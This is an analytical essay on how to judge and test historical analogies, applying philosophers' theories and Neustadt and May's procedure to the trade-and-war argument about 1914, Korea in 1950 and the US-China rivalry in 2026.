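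Even so, applying Hesse's causal condition reveals a gap in the trade argument that counting does not. The 1914 column contains heavy trade and a war, and the argument is that the trade failed to stop the war. This establishes only that the two occurred together. Without an explanation of why trade failed, the argument gives no reason to expect it to fail again.

A restraint can work well and still fail once. Suppose, with invented figures, that heavy trade lowers the chance that a crisis ends in war from 20 percent to 5 percent. After ten separate crises, the chance that at least one has ended in war is still about 40 percent, compared with about 89 percent without the trade. An observer who looked only at the crisis that led to war would conclude that trade was useless, though in this example it prevented most wars.

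Gartzke and Lupu make the same point about the real record. The war of 1914 shows that trade does not guarantee peace, but trade may still make war less likely. To test this, they compared crises between 1871 and 1913 in two parts of Europe. The better-connected powers, above all Britain, France, Germany and Russia, generally settled a series of serious crises without fighting each other. Among the less connected states of the east, crises often led to war. The war of 1914 began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Austria-Hungary's total trade was only about 16 percent of its output, the second lowest after Portugal in one ranking of sixteen European economies, and Serbia traded very little.

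This evidence has weaknesses, some of which Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge. Their data had no figure for Serbia's trade in 1913. They did not trace whether concern for trade made leaders back down in particular crises, so they show a correlation between trade and peace but not that one caused the other. The eastern states also had other reasons to fight, since the Ottoman Empire was losing its European territory and its neighbours wanted it. Germany and Russia, the most dependent pair in the table, were among the first great powers to declare war on each other. Gartzke and Lupu think this happened because Germany and Russia, to make their alliance promises credible, committed themselves so firmly to Austria-Hungary and Serbia that they left the decision for war to states with less trade to lose.

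### Gentner's systematicity

The strength of an analogy can also depend on how its parts are connected. Gentner's principle of systematicity is that people should, and do, prefer to carry over a feature that belongs to a connected system of relations rather than an isolated one. A mapping is more systematic if it matches relations between relations, such as "A caused B, which made C happen", as well as single facts. Gentner and her colleagues built this idea into a computer program, the structure-mapping engine, which scores possible mappings by their structure.

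By this standard, the bare trade argument is weak, because it matches only one relation, "trades heavily with", and carries over only one outcome. A version based on Mulligan's book is much stronger. According to Engelsberg Ideas' review of the book, *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, Mulligan argues that trade and finance restrained the European powers for decades but also made them vulnerable to one another. During a confrontation over Morocco in 1911, French investors withdrew their money, putting German markets under pressure and forcing Berlin to back down. Germany responded partly by enlarging its army. French governments directed loans to Russia and Serbia to build up those countries' armies, and British planners studied how to ruin the German economy in a war.

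In this account, dependence gives a rival the power to do harm, the threat of harm leads governments to arm, and arming makes the next crisis more dangerous. Much of this causal chain has a present counterpart. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips since 2022, and China restricted exports of rare-earth metals in 2025. Anyone who follows Gentner should therefore take Mulligan's version more seriously than the bare argument.

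But a connected story is not always likely to be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica in more connected respects than ancient Mars does. Judged by systematicity, life on Mars today would be better supported than life on ancient Mars, which is wrong because cold makes life less likely.

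Close trade may make war less likely, yet people who fear a great war often list it as a similarity between 1914 and the present. If trade does reduce the risk, two rivals that hardly traded would be in more danger than the United States and China, although they would resemble the Europe of 1914 less. Systematicity does not distinguish between causes that promote an outcome and causes that prevent it.

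It can also undervalue surface likeness. Ancient Moche pots from Peru have odd marks on their necks. Potters in modern Peru make similar marks to recognise their own pots after sharing a kiln, and archaeologists have inferred that the Moche marks also showed ownership. This inference is reasonable, and it depends heavily on the marks looking alike.

### Bartha's two tests

In Bartha's articulation model, the person making an analogy must first state exactly how the known features of the source are connected with the feature to be carried over. This connection, which he calls the prior association, may be a cause, a mathematical proof, an explanation or a strong correlation, so Franklin's argument qualifies. Second, there must be no compelling reason to think the same connection could not hold in the target, a requirement he calls potential for generalization.

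Bartha's clearest example is mathematical. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone might conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have a given total length. To judge the conjecture, Bartha looks at the proof for rectangles. Two adjacent sides have a fixed sum *c*, so if one side is *x* the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), and calculus shows that this is largest when *x* is half of *c*. The proof uses a fixed sum, a product and a method for finding the largest value. Boxes have a counterpart for each of these, so the conjecture is a good one. Boxes and rectangles differ in many other ways, but these differences don't matter because the proof doesn't use them.

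*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes a two-part test of an analogy's critical factors, which are the features that the prior association depends on. At least one critical factor must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to be absent there. If an analogy passes, its conclusion is a serious possibility that deserves investigation, though passing doesn't make it probable.

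The bare trade argument fails because it lacks a connection between trade and the failure to prevent war. Historians and political scientists have proposed several connections, and each one makes the argument a different analogy.

| Why trade failed to prevent war | Critical factors | Present counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances: the war began between states with little trade, and their allies followed them | A poorly connected state that can draw a great power into war | North Korea, an ally of China, fits well; Taiwan, which trades heavily with both powers, does not |
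| Vulnerability: dependence made governments afraid of a cut-off, so they armed | Goods or money that a rival can withhold, and leaders who respond with force | Both governments restrict exports that the other needs |
| Security: leaders cared more about security than commerce | A threat that leaders consider vital | Depends on what each government believes about the other's aims |
| Wartime trade: war does not end trade, so it costs less than people suppose | Goods that enemies would go on selling to each other | Unclear, and may differ from product to product |

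The political scientist Dale Copeland makes a version of the vulnerability argument. According to a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, he argues that leaders worry about future access to vital markets and that their efforts to secure it can lead to conflict. The reviewer finds the idea sensible but has concerns about the theory and the research design. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* concludes that states often have good reason to trade with their enemies, and more reason if their economies depend on each other. It also concludes that economic ties could not keep a US-China conflict from escalating.

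Spelling out the causal connection changes what an official should watch. If alliances caused the war in 1914, the heavy trade between Washington and Beijing is a real restraint, and the danger lies with a third state that has little to lose. If vulnerability caused it, the trade is part of the danger, and reducing dependence could make both governments calmer, though a sudden cut might be what they fear. The slogan "trade did not prevent war in 1914" is consistent with both explanations, so it supports neither policy.

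Bartha's model requires a good account of the source. That is easy for a proof about rectangles, but historians still disagree about 1914. The test is also lenient. The vulnerability analogy passes it, and so does the opposite argument, that trade restrained Britain, France and Germany through decades of crises and may restrain the United States and China too. An official who applied the test to both would have two serious possibilities and no way to choose between them.

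### Norton's case against general rules

Norton thinks philosophers are wrong to look for a set of rules for judging analogies, and expects that no such set will ever be complete. A simple rule allows bad inferences, such as that the moon's "seas" contain water, so philosophers add conditions, and then new counterexamples appear. Hesse's rule needs a general account of causation, but she listed several rival accounts, and philosophers still don't agree on one. Bartha's model allows several kinds of connection, so it needs a good theory of each.

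He holds that a particular fact about the two cases, which he calls the fact of analogy, justifies each good analogy. When Galileo compared the moon with the Earth, that fact was that the dark patches on the moon and the shadows of mountains on Earth form in the same way, when something blocks straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, Galileo could have compared the moon with a face turning towards a lantern instead, and the Earth was just a familiar example.

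Norton's discussion of the atomic nucleus shows how scientists treat such questions. In the 1930s physicists compared the nucleus with a drop of liquid. Like a drop, it has a volume roughly proportional to the number of particles in it, and its energy includes a term for its surface. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed such likenesses in a well-known textbook, along with the differences, chiefly that the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics while the molecules in a drop behave classically. They then worked out what the comparison predicted and checked the predictions against experiments, rather than weighing one list against the other. The predicted energy levels were too far apart, but the model was right about which nuclei are close to splitting. Physicists needed these measurements to learn that the analogy was good for one conclusion and poor for the other.

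On Norton's view, the strength of the trade argument is an empirical question. It depends on a fact that covers both Europe in 1914 and the two powers today, perhaps that heavy trade does little to restrain great powers that feel threatened. In a later article for a general audience, *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war*, Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that the lessons of 1914 apply only if economics and war are related now as they were then, which they call "an important if".

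Statistical research hasn't settled whether trade makes conflict less likely. Gartzke and Lupu's 2012 survey includes several studies in which states that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, were less likely to fight. But Katherine Barbieri found the opposite for 1870 to 1938, and Michael Ward, Randolph Siverson and Xun Cao found no relationship after allowing for geography and for the way disputes cluster together. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny found clearer evidence that conflict reduces trade than that trade reduces conflict. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney argued that scholars should look at tariffs instead of the amount of trade, and found that states with lower trade barriers were less prone to conflict between 1865 and 1914. If they are right, rising tariffs between the United States and China are more worrying than the volume of trade between them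 would indicate.

### The dispute between Norton and Bartha

Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal formula exists. His main objection to Norton is that the fact of analogy often comes at the end of the reasoning, as "a magnet that draws us towards an end point" rather than an engine. A mathematician can see that the conjecture about the cube is reasonable without knowing the general theorem that covers rectangles, boxes and their counterparts in higher dimensions. With that theorem, the result about the cube follows directly and the analogy is no longer needed.

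He has a second example from physics. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. In the nineteenth century George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney suggested that the cause might resemble whatever makes a tuning fork or a violin string sound at certain pitches, and physicists looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea failed. Bartha thinks it was still reasonable at the time, and that a theory of analogy should count it as reasonable. On Norton's account nothing justified it, since nobody had independent evidence that atoms vibrate like strings.

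Norton (2020) accepts that consequence in *Author's responses*. The supposed fact was false, because the frequencies come from quantum jumps within the atom, so he calls the inference an inductive fallacy. He thinks Bartha has confused how people find good analogies with what makes them good. In his view, scientists need not know what justifies their reasoning, just as many physicists rely on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, without knowing it. An analogy is justified if a true fact supports it, even if nobody can state that fact, and is otherwise a fallacy, however well it fits a pattern. Norton grants that an account like Bartha's could be useful to people looking for analogies. In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha (2022) describes such models as broadly compatible with Norton's position and says they clarify an analogy's structure and minimum requirements.

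Much of Norton and Bartha's disagreement comes from judging analogies at different moments. Norton judges Stoney's inference by what physicists know now, and Bartha by what they knew in 1871. Officials in a crisis are in Stoney's position because they can't wait until historians establish whether trade restrains great powers. Their argument is good if the facts behind it are true, but knowing that doesn't help them much by itself. Bartha gives them a way to decide which comparisons deserve attention.

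Norton's view is stronger when someone wants to act on a comparison. An analogy that passes Bartha's test is only a possibility worth investigating, and investigating it means looking for the kind of fact Norton describes. Physicists spent some effort on Stoney's idea before they dropped it. A government that treats an equally untested idea about trade as established may cut off trade that was helping to keep the peace, or rely on trade to keep the peace when it wasn't helping.

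### Stating the causal claim and testing it

The table shows how the bare argument fares under each test, and how it fares when the vulnerability explanation supplies the missing cause.

| Test | "Trade did not prevent war in 1914, so it will not now" | The same argument with the vulnerability explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook guidelines | Some support, depending on which likenesses and differences people list | More support, because it concerns causes |
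| Hesse's requirements | Fails: no causal relation in the source | Open: nuclear weapons may be an essential difference |
| Gentner's systematicity | Weak: a single isolated match | Strong: a connected chain of events |
| Bartha's two tests | Fails: no prior association | Passes as a possibility worth investigating |
| Norton's fact of analogy | Unjustified on present evidence | Open until someone shows that dependence has this effect |

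Whether nuclear weapons are an essential difference depends on the conclusion being drawn. They may not matter much if the conclusion is only that dependence makes governments arm, but they matter a great deal if it is that the arming will end in war, because leaders in 1914 had no reason to expect a war to destroy their countries within hours.

The argument improves wherever somebody adds a cause, which suggests stating the cause directly. In 1879 the economist and logician Stanley Jevons, whom Norton quotes, advised people never to be satisfied with "mere analogy" and to look for the general laws governing a case. For the trade argument, we could state and test such a law without mentioning 1914. It might be that when a great power depends on goods or money that a rival can cut off, it tends to arm and take greater risks, and this outweighs its fear of losing the trade.

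A test of the claim would compare cases where dependence on trade was followed by war with cases where it was not. Japan, which depended on American oil, attacked the United States in December 1941, about four months after Washington cut off the supply. West Germany bought more and more Soviet gas from the 1970s, and the two countries stayed at peace. If the claim is right, one of the factors it names should explain the difference, such as whether either side threatened to stop the trade. The claim also implies that, before 1914, the governments most exposed to foreign pressure increased their armies most after they felt it. Germany enlarged its army after 1911, but this is weak evidence because Mulligan chose the example to illustrate his argument.

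The analogy still has some uses that the general claim lacks. One counterexample, the outbreak of war in 1914, is enough to refute the idea that heavy trade makes war between great powers impossible. It doesn't refute Pinker, who said only that war was unlikely.

A single case can also reveal a mechanism that is not visible in broad statistics. Many studies of trade and war use pairs of countries, so Germany and Russia appear in their data only as a pair that traded heavily and fought. The history of July 1914 shows that a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew them into war. Someone who knows that history would check the trade between the United States and China, but would also ask which smaller states could draw them into a war and how much each of those states would lose by starting one.

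## How can an analogy be tested before anyone acts on it?

A test that officials can use in a crisis has to work within days and on incomplete information. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), a study of American decisions, the Harvard historian Ernest May found that officials seldom tested their analogies. According to Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* (2010), he concluded that policymakers tend to seize the first analogy that comes to mind, without looking for others or asking how well it fits or how it might mislead them. RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) adds that he thought they usually relied on recent events and so treated new conflicts like the last one.

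Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026) quotes May as writing that an analogy can properly "point out criteria for a choice" but should not determine the choice. Korea gave Johnson good reason to ask whether China would join the war in Vietnam, but he could answer that question only with evidence about China in 1965.

Officials complain that scholars are much better at condemning bad uses of history than at explaining how to use it well (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016). May tried to explain this in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which he wrote with Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised Presidents Truman, Kennedy and Johnson. The book grew out of a course they taught at Harvard to mid-career legislators, ambassadors and military officers.

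### Neustadt and May's procedure

The parts of the procedure that bear most directly on analogies are these:

1. Write down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear, and what people presume.
2. When somebody proposes an analogy, list the likenesses and differences between then and now.
3. Trace the history of the issue back to its start.
4. Ask what new fact would change each important presumption.

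Listing what is known, unclear and presumed is meant to make people ask what the problem is before asking what to do about it, as The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time* explains. Presumptions need the most attention because people act on them as if they were established facts, while they already recognize that the unclear items are uncertain.

May told his students to write the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draw a line down the middle, and list similarities on one side and differences on the other. Keynes called these the known positive and negative analogy. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, reports that May wanted further discussion unless there were at least three of each. This minimum rules out very little, because similarities are so easy to find. Neustadt and May also sorted the entries by subject, such as local conditions, world politics and domestic politics,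 which makes it harder to fill a page with similarities of one kind.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May borrowed a habit for learning the history of an issue from Avram Goldberg, who ran a chain of grocery stores. Goldberg asked his managers to tell him the story rather than asking what the problem was. To get the story of an issue, officials can draw a timeline, starting with the earliest date that seems important, and ask who did what, where, how and why.

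One such question could have prevented a crisis in 1979. That summer American officials learned that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba. Senator Frank Church demanded their withdrawal, and President Jimmy Carter's government treated them as a new Soviet challenge. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, nobody asked when the troops had arrived. They had almost certainly been there since 1962, and Kennedy had let the matter drop. By the time officials discovered this, the Senate had lost months in which it might have ratified an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Carter gave up on ratification after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December.

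Neustadt and May called the last step Alexander's question, after Russell Alexander, a public-health expert. In 1976 he sat on a committee that was considering vaccinating the entire American population against swine flu, after a soldier had died of it. Alexander asked his colleagues what new evidence would change their minds, but they did not pursue the question. President Gerald Ford, thinking of the influenza epidemic of 1918, went ahead. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Neustadt and May also suggested asking advisers what odds they would give on an outcome and how much they would bet, because two people who both call success "likely" may have quite different odds in mind.

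### Korea, 1950

Before North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, American policy was to keep troops out of Korea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had consistently advised this and Truman had approved it twice, according to American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy*. Within a week of the invasion, he sent American soldiers to fight there. He later wrote that he had remembered how "each time that the democracies failed to act" they had encouraged the aggressors, as when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany annexed Austria in 1938.

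Truman met his advisers at Blair House on the evening of 26 June, and nobody mentions the 1930s in the discussion recorded in the Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950). Advisers cannot test a comparison that the president has not said aloud, so somebody has to ask him what the crisis reminds him of before any list can help. The record does contain enough to separate what officials knew that night from what they were guessing.

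| | The situation on 26 June 1950 |
|---|---|
| Known | North Korea had crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, in force |
| Known | The United Nations Security Council had called on it to withdraw |
| Known | The South Korean army was in serious trouble |
| Unclear | Whether American aircraft and ships could save the South without ground troops |
| Unclear | Where the next attack might come, with Formosa (Taiwan) and Iran as the leading guesses |
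| Presumed | The Soviet Union was behind the invasion and was testing American resolve |
| Presumed | Communist leaders would attack elsewhere if the United States did nothing |

The presumption about Moscow was partly right. Soviet documents that became public after the Cold War show that the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, repeatedly asked Stalin for permission to attack and that Stalin gave it in early 1950. But the idea was Kim's, so the invasion was less clearly the first step in a Soviet campaign of conquest.

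A list of likenesses and differences between Korea and the 1930s might have looked like this.

| Subject | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Local conditions | An army invaded a weaker neighbour | Both Korean governments claimed the whole country, and the border between them was only five years old |
| World politics | An international body condemned the attack | The Security Council was willing to support the use of force, which the League of Nations never was |
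| Military danger | Leaders feared that more attacks would follow | The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, and communist China bordered North Korea |
| Domestic politics | Leaders remembered a world war and did not want another | Republicans were already accusing Truman of having "lost" China to communism |

Few of these differences count against defending South Korea, a decision Neustadt and May supported. The differences matter much more to the next question, whether to restore the border or to conquer the North and unify the country. Truman's first public aim was modest. In his statement of 26 June (Truman Library, 1950), he supported the Security Council's demand that the invaders withdraw north of the parallel. That evening he told his advisers that American forces should take no action north of it, and added, "not yet".

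Neustadt and May argue that Truman's own analogy should have led him to stop at the border between the two Koreas. In the 1930s, the League of Nations had failed to halt aggressors and make them give back what they had taken. Driving North Korea out of the South would have avoided repeating that failure, but destroying the North Korean state went well beyond that. They think writing out the comparison might have made this clear to him.

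But the 1930s suggest another lesson. By 1945 the Allies had crossed Germany's border, occupied the country and replaced its government, so someone who thought of Kim as a small Hitler could have concluded that he had to be removed too. Listing the likenesses would have raised the question of which part of the story to copy, though it would not have settled it. It would also have brought up the fact that the Allies had needed a world war to win that kind of victory.

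The history of the issue gave Truman an argument for crossing the 38th parallel. The United States and the Soviet Union had divided Korea in 1945, and from 1947 the United Nations General Assembly had passed resolutions calling for a united and independent country. Rival governments took power in 1948 and fought "numerous armed clashes" along the parallel, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). An official who drew this timeline could reasonably have described the war as a chance to unify Korea, as the United Nations had wanted since 1947.

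Truman's staff did ask what would make an advance into North Korea too dangerous. The National Security Council's executive secretary circulated their draft, NSC 81, for a meeting on 7 September (Lay, 1950, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1950, Korea, Volume VII*). The staff thought unifying Korea would be in the American interest only if it did not create a substantial risk of a general war with the Soviet Union or China. They recommended allowing operations in the North provided that no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered it and that neither country had announced it would send any or threatened to resist. Only South Korean troops were to operate near the Chinese and Soviet borders.

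Truman approved a revised version, with the same conditions, on 11 September. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but American officials dismissed the warning. American troops crossed within days, and General MacArthur soon sent them towards the Chinese border. By the end of the year Chinese armies had driven them out of the North.

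The American government had therefore asked a version of Alexander's question and then ignored the answer. It had no rule for who would judge whether a warning met the conditions, or for what had to happen if one did. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also points to a political motive, since a victory in the North would have shown Republicans that Democrats could roll back communism. Neustadt and May's lists would probably have made Truman choose his aim more deliberately, but they seem less likely to have made him stop in October, when his army was winning and an election was a month away.

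### Several cases, with the same questions

Even a careful list covers only the source case that somebody happened to propose. Neustadt and May therefore advised officials to consider a wider range of cases, as The Strategist notes, and this helps most if some of the cases support the opposite conclusion. Ali Wyne's *History Isn't a Playbook* (War on the Rocks, 2016) quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman on two cases that conflict in this way. People who want to limit a war can cite MacArthur's advance of 1950, while those who worry about limits can cite the Gulf War of 1991, which left Saddam Hussein in power. An official who considers both has to explain which of them the present war resembles, and why.

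The comparison can also change what people think is at stake. Most American writers compare the rivalry with China to the Cold War. American Affairs' *Analogy and Strategy* uses Neustadt and May's lists to compare it instead with the rivalry between Britain and the United States from 1901 to 1910, when the rising power was mainly an economic competitor. In 1906 the United States had 15 battleships to Britain's 61. Seen this way, the central problems are tariffs, industry and technology. But an unfamiliar analogy needs as much checking as a familiar one. The essay's main likeness, that China's challenge is also more economic than military, is open to dispute because China's navy now has more ships than the American one.

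Reviewers have criticised *Thinking in Time* for not comparing its own cases systematically. Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, reports that Margaret Jane Wyszomirski thought this made the book less useful to scholars. The political scientist Alexander George had already described a more systematic method in 1979, which he called structured, focused comparison. It is structured because the researcher asks the same general questions about every case, and focused because the questions cover only what bears on the problem. George and Richard Smoke had used this method in a 1974 book on eleven occasions when the United States tried to deter an attack or might have done so. They found that some challengers got round American deterrence by quickly presenting an accomplished fact, some by making a small probe that they could call off, and others by applying pressure gradually.

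The method suits Truman's problem in September 1950. A government that has driven back an invader could ask the same questions about several wars before deciding whether to overthrow the invader's government.

| War | Did the defenders go on to overthrow the invader's government? | Did a neighbouring great power threaten to enter? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | They tried to | Yes, China | China entered, and the war lasted until 1953 |
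| Uganda and Tanzania, 1978–79 | Yes | No, though Libya sent troops to help Uganda | Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, fell in April 1979 |
| Falkland Islands, 1982 | No | No | Argentina's military ruler resigned within days |
| Kuwait, 1991 | No | No | Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq until the American invasion of 2003 |

The Korean War on its own suggests that advancing into the invader's country after driving its army out is a mistake. Tanzania did this in Uganda and won, and the most obvious difference is that it did not have to fight a power like China. Four wars cannot prove that a neighbour's threat determines whether an advance succeeds, and a different choice of wars might have suggested another answer. But asking the same questions about each war at least keeps a writer from describing Korea in terms of China and Kuwait in terms of Saddam Hussein, as most arguments about these two wars do.

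### Deciding in advance what would count against the analogy

Alexander's question also applies to a whole analogy. The Strategist recommends that officials ask what new evidence would make the comparison implausible. They need to answer before the evidence arrives, as with any vague forecast.

If Korea was the first move in a campaign like Hitler's, other attacks should have followed. American officials saw this, and at the Blair House meeting the army's leaders reported that they had asked for information from all over the world about Soviet preparations. By September no attack on Formosa or Iran had come. That could mean that the parallel with the 1930s was wrong or that Truman's firm response had deterred the attacks, so the absence of further attacks was a poor test. Evidence of preparations made before 25 June would have been a better test, because an American response in late June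 could not have removed it. Troops massed on the Iranian border that spring would have supported the analogy, and their absence would have weakened it.

### Applied history at Harvard

In 2016 Graham Allison, a political scientist, and Niall Ferguson, a historian, started the Applied History Project at Harvard's Belfer Center to build on Neustadt and May's work. They define applied history as an explicit attempt to "illuminate current challenges and choices" by analysing precedents and analogues. Most historians start from a past event and try to explain it, while applied historians start from a present decision and search the past for help, including clues about what may happen and what a policy might lead to. Allison and Ferguson also proposed that the president should have a council of historical advisers, like the Council of Economic Advisers.

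Starting from the decision makes the work useful to officials, but it can also tempt the historian to look for a past that suits the policy, as the sceptics say. Even an honest comparison can replace study of the present. The journalist George Packer, writing about the use of Vietnam in debates on Afghanistan in 2009, warned against the temptation "to let the outcome of A do the thinking for you".

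Allison tried May's two-column exercise in 2014, in an essay that Quartz republished as *Could World War III be coming?* He listed seven similarities and seven differences between 1914 and the present. Some of the differences made war look more likely, so he could not simply count the similarities as evidence for war and the differences as evidence against it. He concluded that a war between the United States and China within a decade was still unlikely, but more likely than he had thought. The decade passed without a war. Because he gave no figures for his estimate before or after the exercise, nobody can tell whether it made his forecast better or worse.

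### Do these procedures improve decisions?

The evidence that such tests help is mostly anecdotal. Neustadt and May taught from cases whose outcomes everyone knew, and hindsight makes it easy to see which question an official should have asked. They did not count how often officials asked good questions and still failed, or asked none and succeeded. They expected only marginal improvements, a somewhat sharper sense of purpose or of danger.

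Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis, in which they thought Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined those carefully. But readers of their book disagree about the role of the comparison with Pearl Harbor. Donato writes that it persuaded Kennedy not to launch a sudden air strike, while Garzon writes that the advisers promptly dismissed it. The tapes don't fully support either version, since the comparison kept coming up for days and Kennedy also had military reasons for rejecting the strike. Kennedy was also not following Neustadt and May's procedure, which they published 24 years later. The crisis shows at most that some of the habits they recommended are compatible with a good outcome.

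The Korea and Vietnam cases are evidence against these exercises. In September 1950 the staff wrote down the conditions for an advance, and in October 1964 George Ball listed the differences between Vietnam and Korea in detail, but neither document changed the policy. The exercises may still be useful, because they may work better when the person making the decision carries them out.

No experiment seems to have tested Neustadt and May's procedure itself. Donato points out that it resembles the structured techniques that American intelligence analysts use. One of these is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares each piece of evidence with several possible explanations. In 2019 the psychologists Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported an experiment that randomly assigned some of fifty intelligence analysts to use this technique. Those analysts skipped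 some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. Their judgements may even have become less consistent. Forecasting experiments with several analogies provide some evidence about one of the other safeguards, but the participants did not have to act on their predictions.

Researchers could test the lists fairly by disguising little-known past crises and asking officials to recommend a policy for each and predict what would happen. Half of the officials, chosen at random, would fill in the lists first. Researchers could then compare both groups' predictions with what happened. Schools that teach mid-career officials, such as Harvard, would be a natural place to try this.

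### Too little time, and slanted lists

Some of these tests are quick enough to use in a crisis. On the evening of 26 June 1950, Truman and his advisers dealt with air and naval support for South Korea, the defence of Formosa, and more aid for the Philippines and Indochina, all in one meeting. That left no time to write a history of Korea, but listing three likenesses and three differences takes only a few minutes, and asking when the Soviet troops had arrived in Cuba took one sentence. Officials had much more time for the decision that went wrong, because the American advance across the parallel came more than three months after the invasion. Staff can also prepare before a crisis begins, since the same few source cases come up in nearly every crisis.

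A more serious difficulty is that the person who writes the list can slant it. McGeorge Bundy's memorandum to Johnson of 30 June 1965 had the form that Neustadt and May later recommended. Over nine pages, Bundy went through likenesses and differences to judge whether the French war in Vietnam was "a useful analogy", and he found hardly any likenesses. But he compared the United States in 1965 with France in 1954, when France had half a million troops in the field and was close to defeat. Neustadt and May thought he should have chosen France in 1950 or 1951, before it had committed so much. France then looked much more like the United States in 1965, and Bundy could have asked whether the United States in 1968 might look like France in 1954. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey had warned Johnson in February that opposition at home would grow if the war escalated.

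Bundy's example suggests two rules that are harder to evade than a minimum number of entries. The past and present cases should be at the same stage, so that a government about to enter a war studies how others entered theirs. Someone who disagrees with the policy should also write the competing list and choose its dates. George Ball would have chosen 1950. Johnson could still have preferred Bundy's version, but he would have had to choose between two accounts of the French war, and Bundy would have had to explain why his account began at the end of the war.

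## How closely does 2026 resemble the years before 1914?

Odd Arne Westad's *The Coming Storm* compares the present with the years before 1914, an obvious analogy on which to practise these tests. The book came out early in 2026, at about the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Westad told the Stimson Center that he wrote it out of "sheer irritation" with people who compare the present to the Cold War. He hopes his own comparison will push governments to settle today's wars before they spread.

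### Westad's likenesses

Westad listed the main similarities in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?* (2026), an interview with James Lindsay. Globalisation is collapsing, mainly because the countries that gained most from it have turned against it as others caught up. The world again has several great powers, nationalism and populism are growing, and terrorism has become international. Lindsay's article for the Council reports another similarity, which Westad called "even more terrifying". Before 1914, some people began to think that if war had to come, it had better come soon.

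The economic part of the comparison is the most detailed. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23 percent in 1890 to 13.5 percent in 1913, according to *The Lamps Are Going Out* in the Claremont Review of Books. Britain had urged other countries to adopt free trade, but the politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs. Westad describes a similar disappointment among Americans in *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), an essay based on the book. The table gives some figures from the essay and the Claremont review.

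| | Before 1914 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Rising power's share of world manufacturing | Germany, 15% in 1913 | China, 28–31% |
| Share of wealth owned by the richest 5% in the leading power | Britain, almost 90% in 1910 | United States, about two-thirds |
| Navies | Britain had 45 battleships and Germany 26 | China has the largest navy |

China is a far bigger industrial power than Germany was, and Germany never came close to outbuilding the British navy. Westad calls British worries about the navy "simply misplaced". He thinks Americans also exaggerate their decline, since the United States still dominates global finance and issues the world's main currency. In his account, resentment at relative decline can do damage even when the decline is mild.

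Most of these similarities also existed in years when the great powers were at peace. Europe had several great powers from 1871 onward, but no two of them fought each other until 1914. When an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria-Hungary in 1898, Vienna did not send Italy an ultimatum. The presence of several great powers or of international terrorism therefore has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and finding both again in 2026 should raise the estimated probability of war only slightly.

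The belief that war is better now than later should count for more, because it gives a government a motive to start a war. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Russia soon began a programme to enlarge its army by 1917, and German generals doubted they could win a war after that.

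Westad reports talk in Beijing that China may now be at the peak of its power relative to other countries, though he adds that not all of its decision-makers agree. Its economy grew by more than 10 percent in 2010, 6 percent in 2019 and, by some estimates, between 2 and 3 percent in 2024. Its population will fall by at least 200 million by 2050. He also told the Stimson Center that officials in Beijing have begun to worry about India, whose population he expects to be close to three times China's in little more than a generation. United Nations projections put India's population only about a third larger than China's in 2050, so on this measure China's position is weakening much more slowly than he suggests.

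A bigger difference is that German generals expected the military balance to turn against them by a known date, whereas China's navy and nuclear arsenal are still growing. The military balance around Taiwan gives China a reason to wait, but its declining number of young workers may be a reason to hurry. Outsiders can't tell which consideration has more influence on Xi Jinping. Whether he thinks time is against China therefore belongs to what Hesse calls the neutral analogy, and the forecast depends on it more than on anything else in Westad's list.

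### Who plays which part?

Westad compares China to Germany, the United States to Britain, and Russia to Austria-Hungary. India corresponds to France, as the Lowy Institute's *In the mirror of the future* explains. These comparisons help with prediction only if each country has the same relationship to the others as its predecessor did. If Russia resembles Austria-Hungary only in being past its peak, the comparison doesn't help predict what Russia will do.

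| Part | Present counterpart | What the country did in 1914 | Does the counterpart do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | China | Promised to support a weaker ally, and planned for war on two land fronts | Supports Russia without promising to fight, and has no such war plan |
| Britain | United States | Left its rival unsure whether it would fight | Yes over Taiwan, but it has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines |
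| Austria-Hungary | Russia | Began a local war that it could not risk without its ally | Began a war, but does not need China's army |
| France | India | Had an alliance with another great power against Germany | No |

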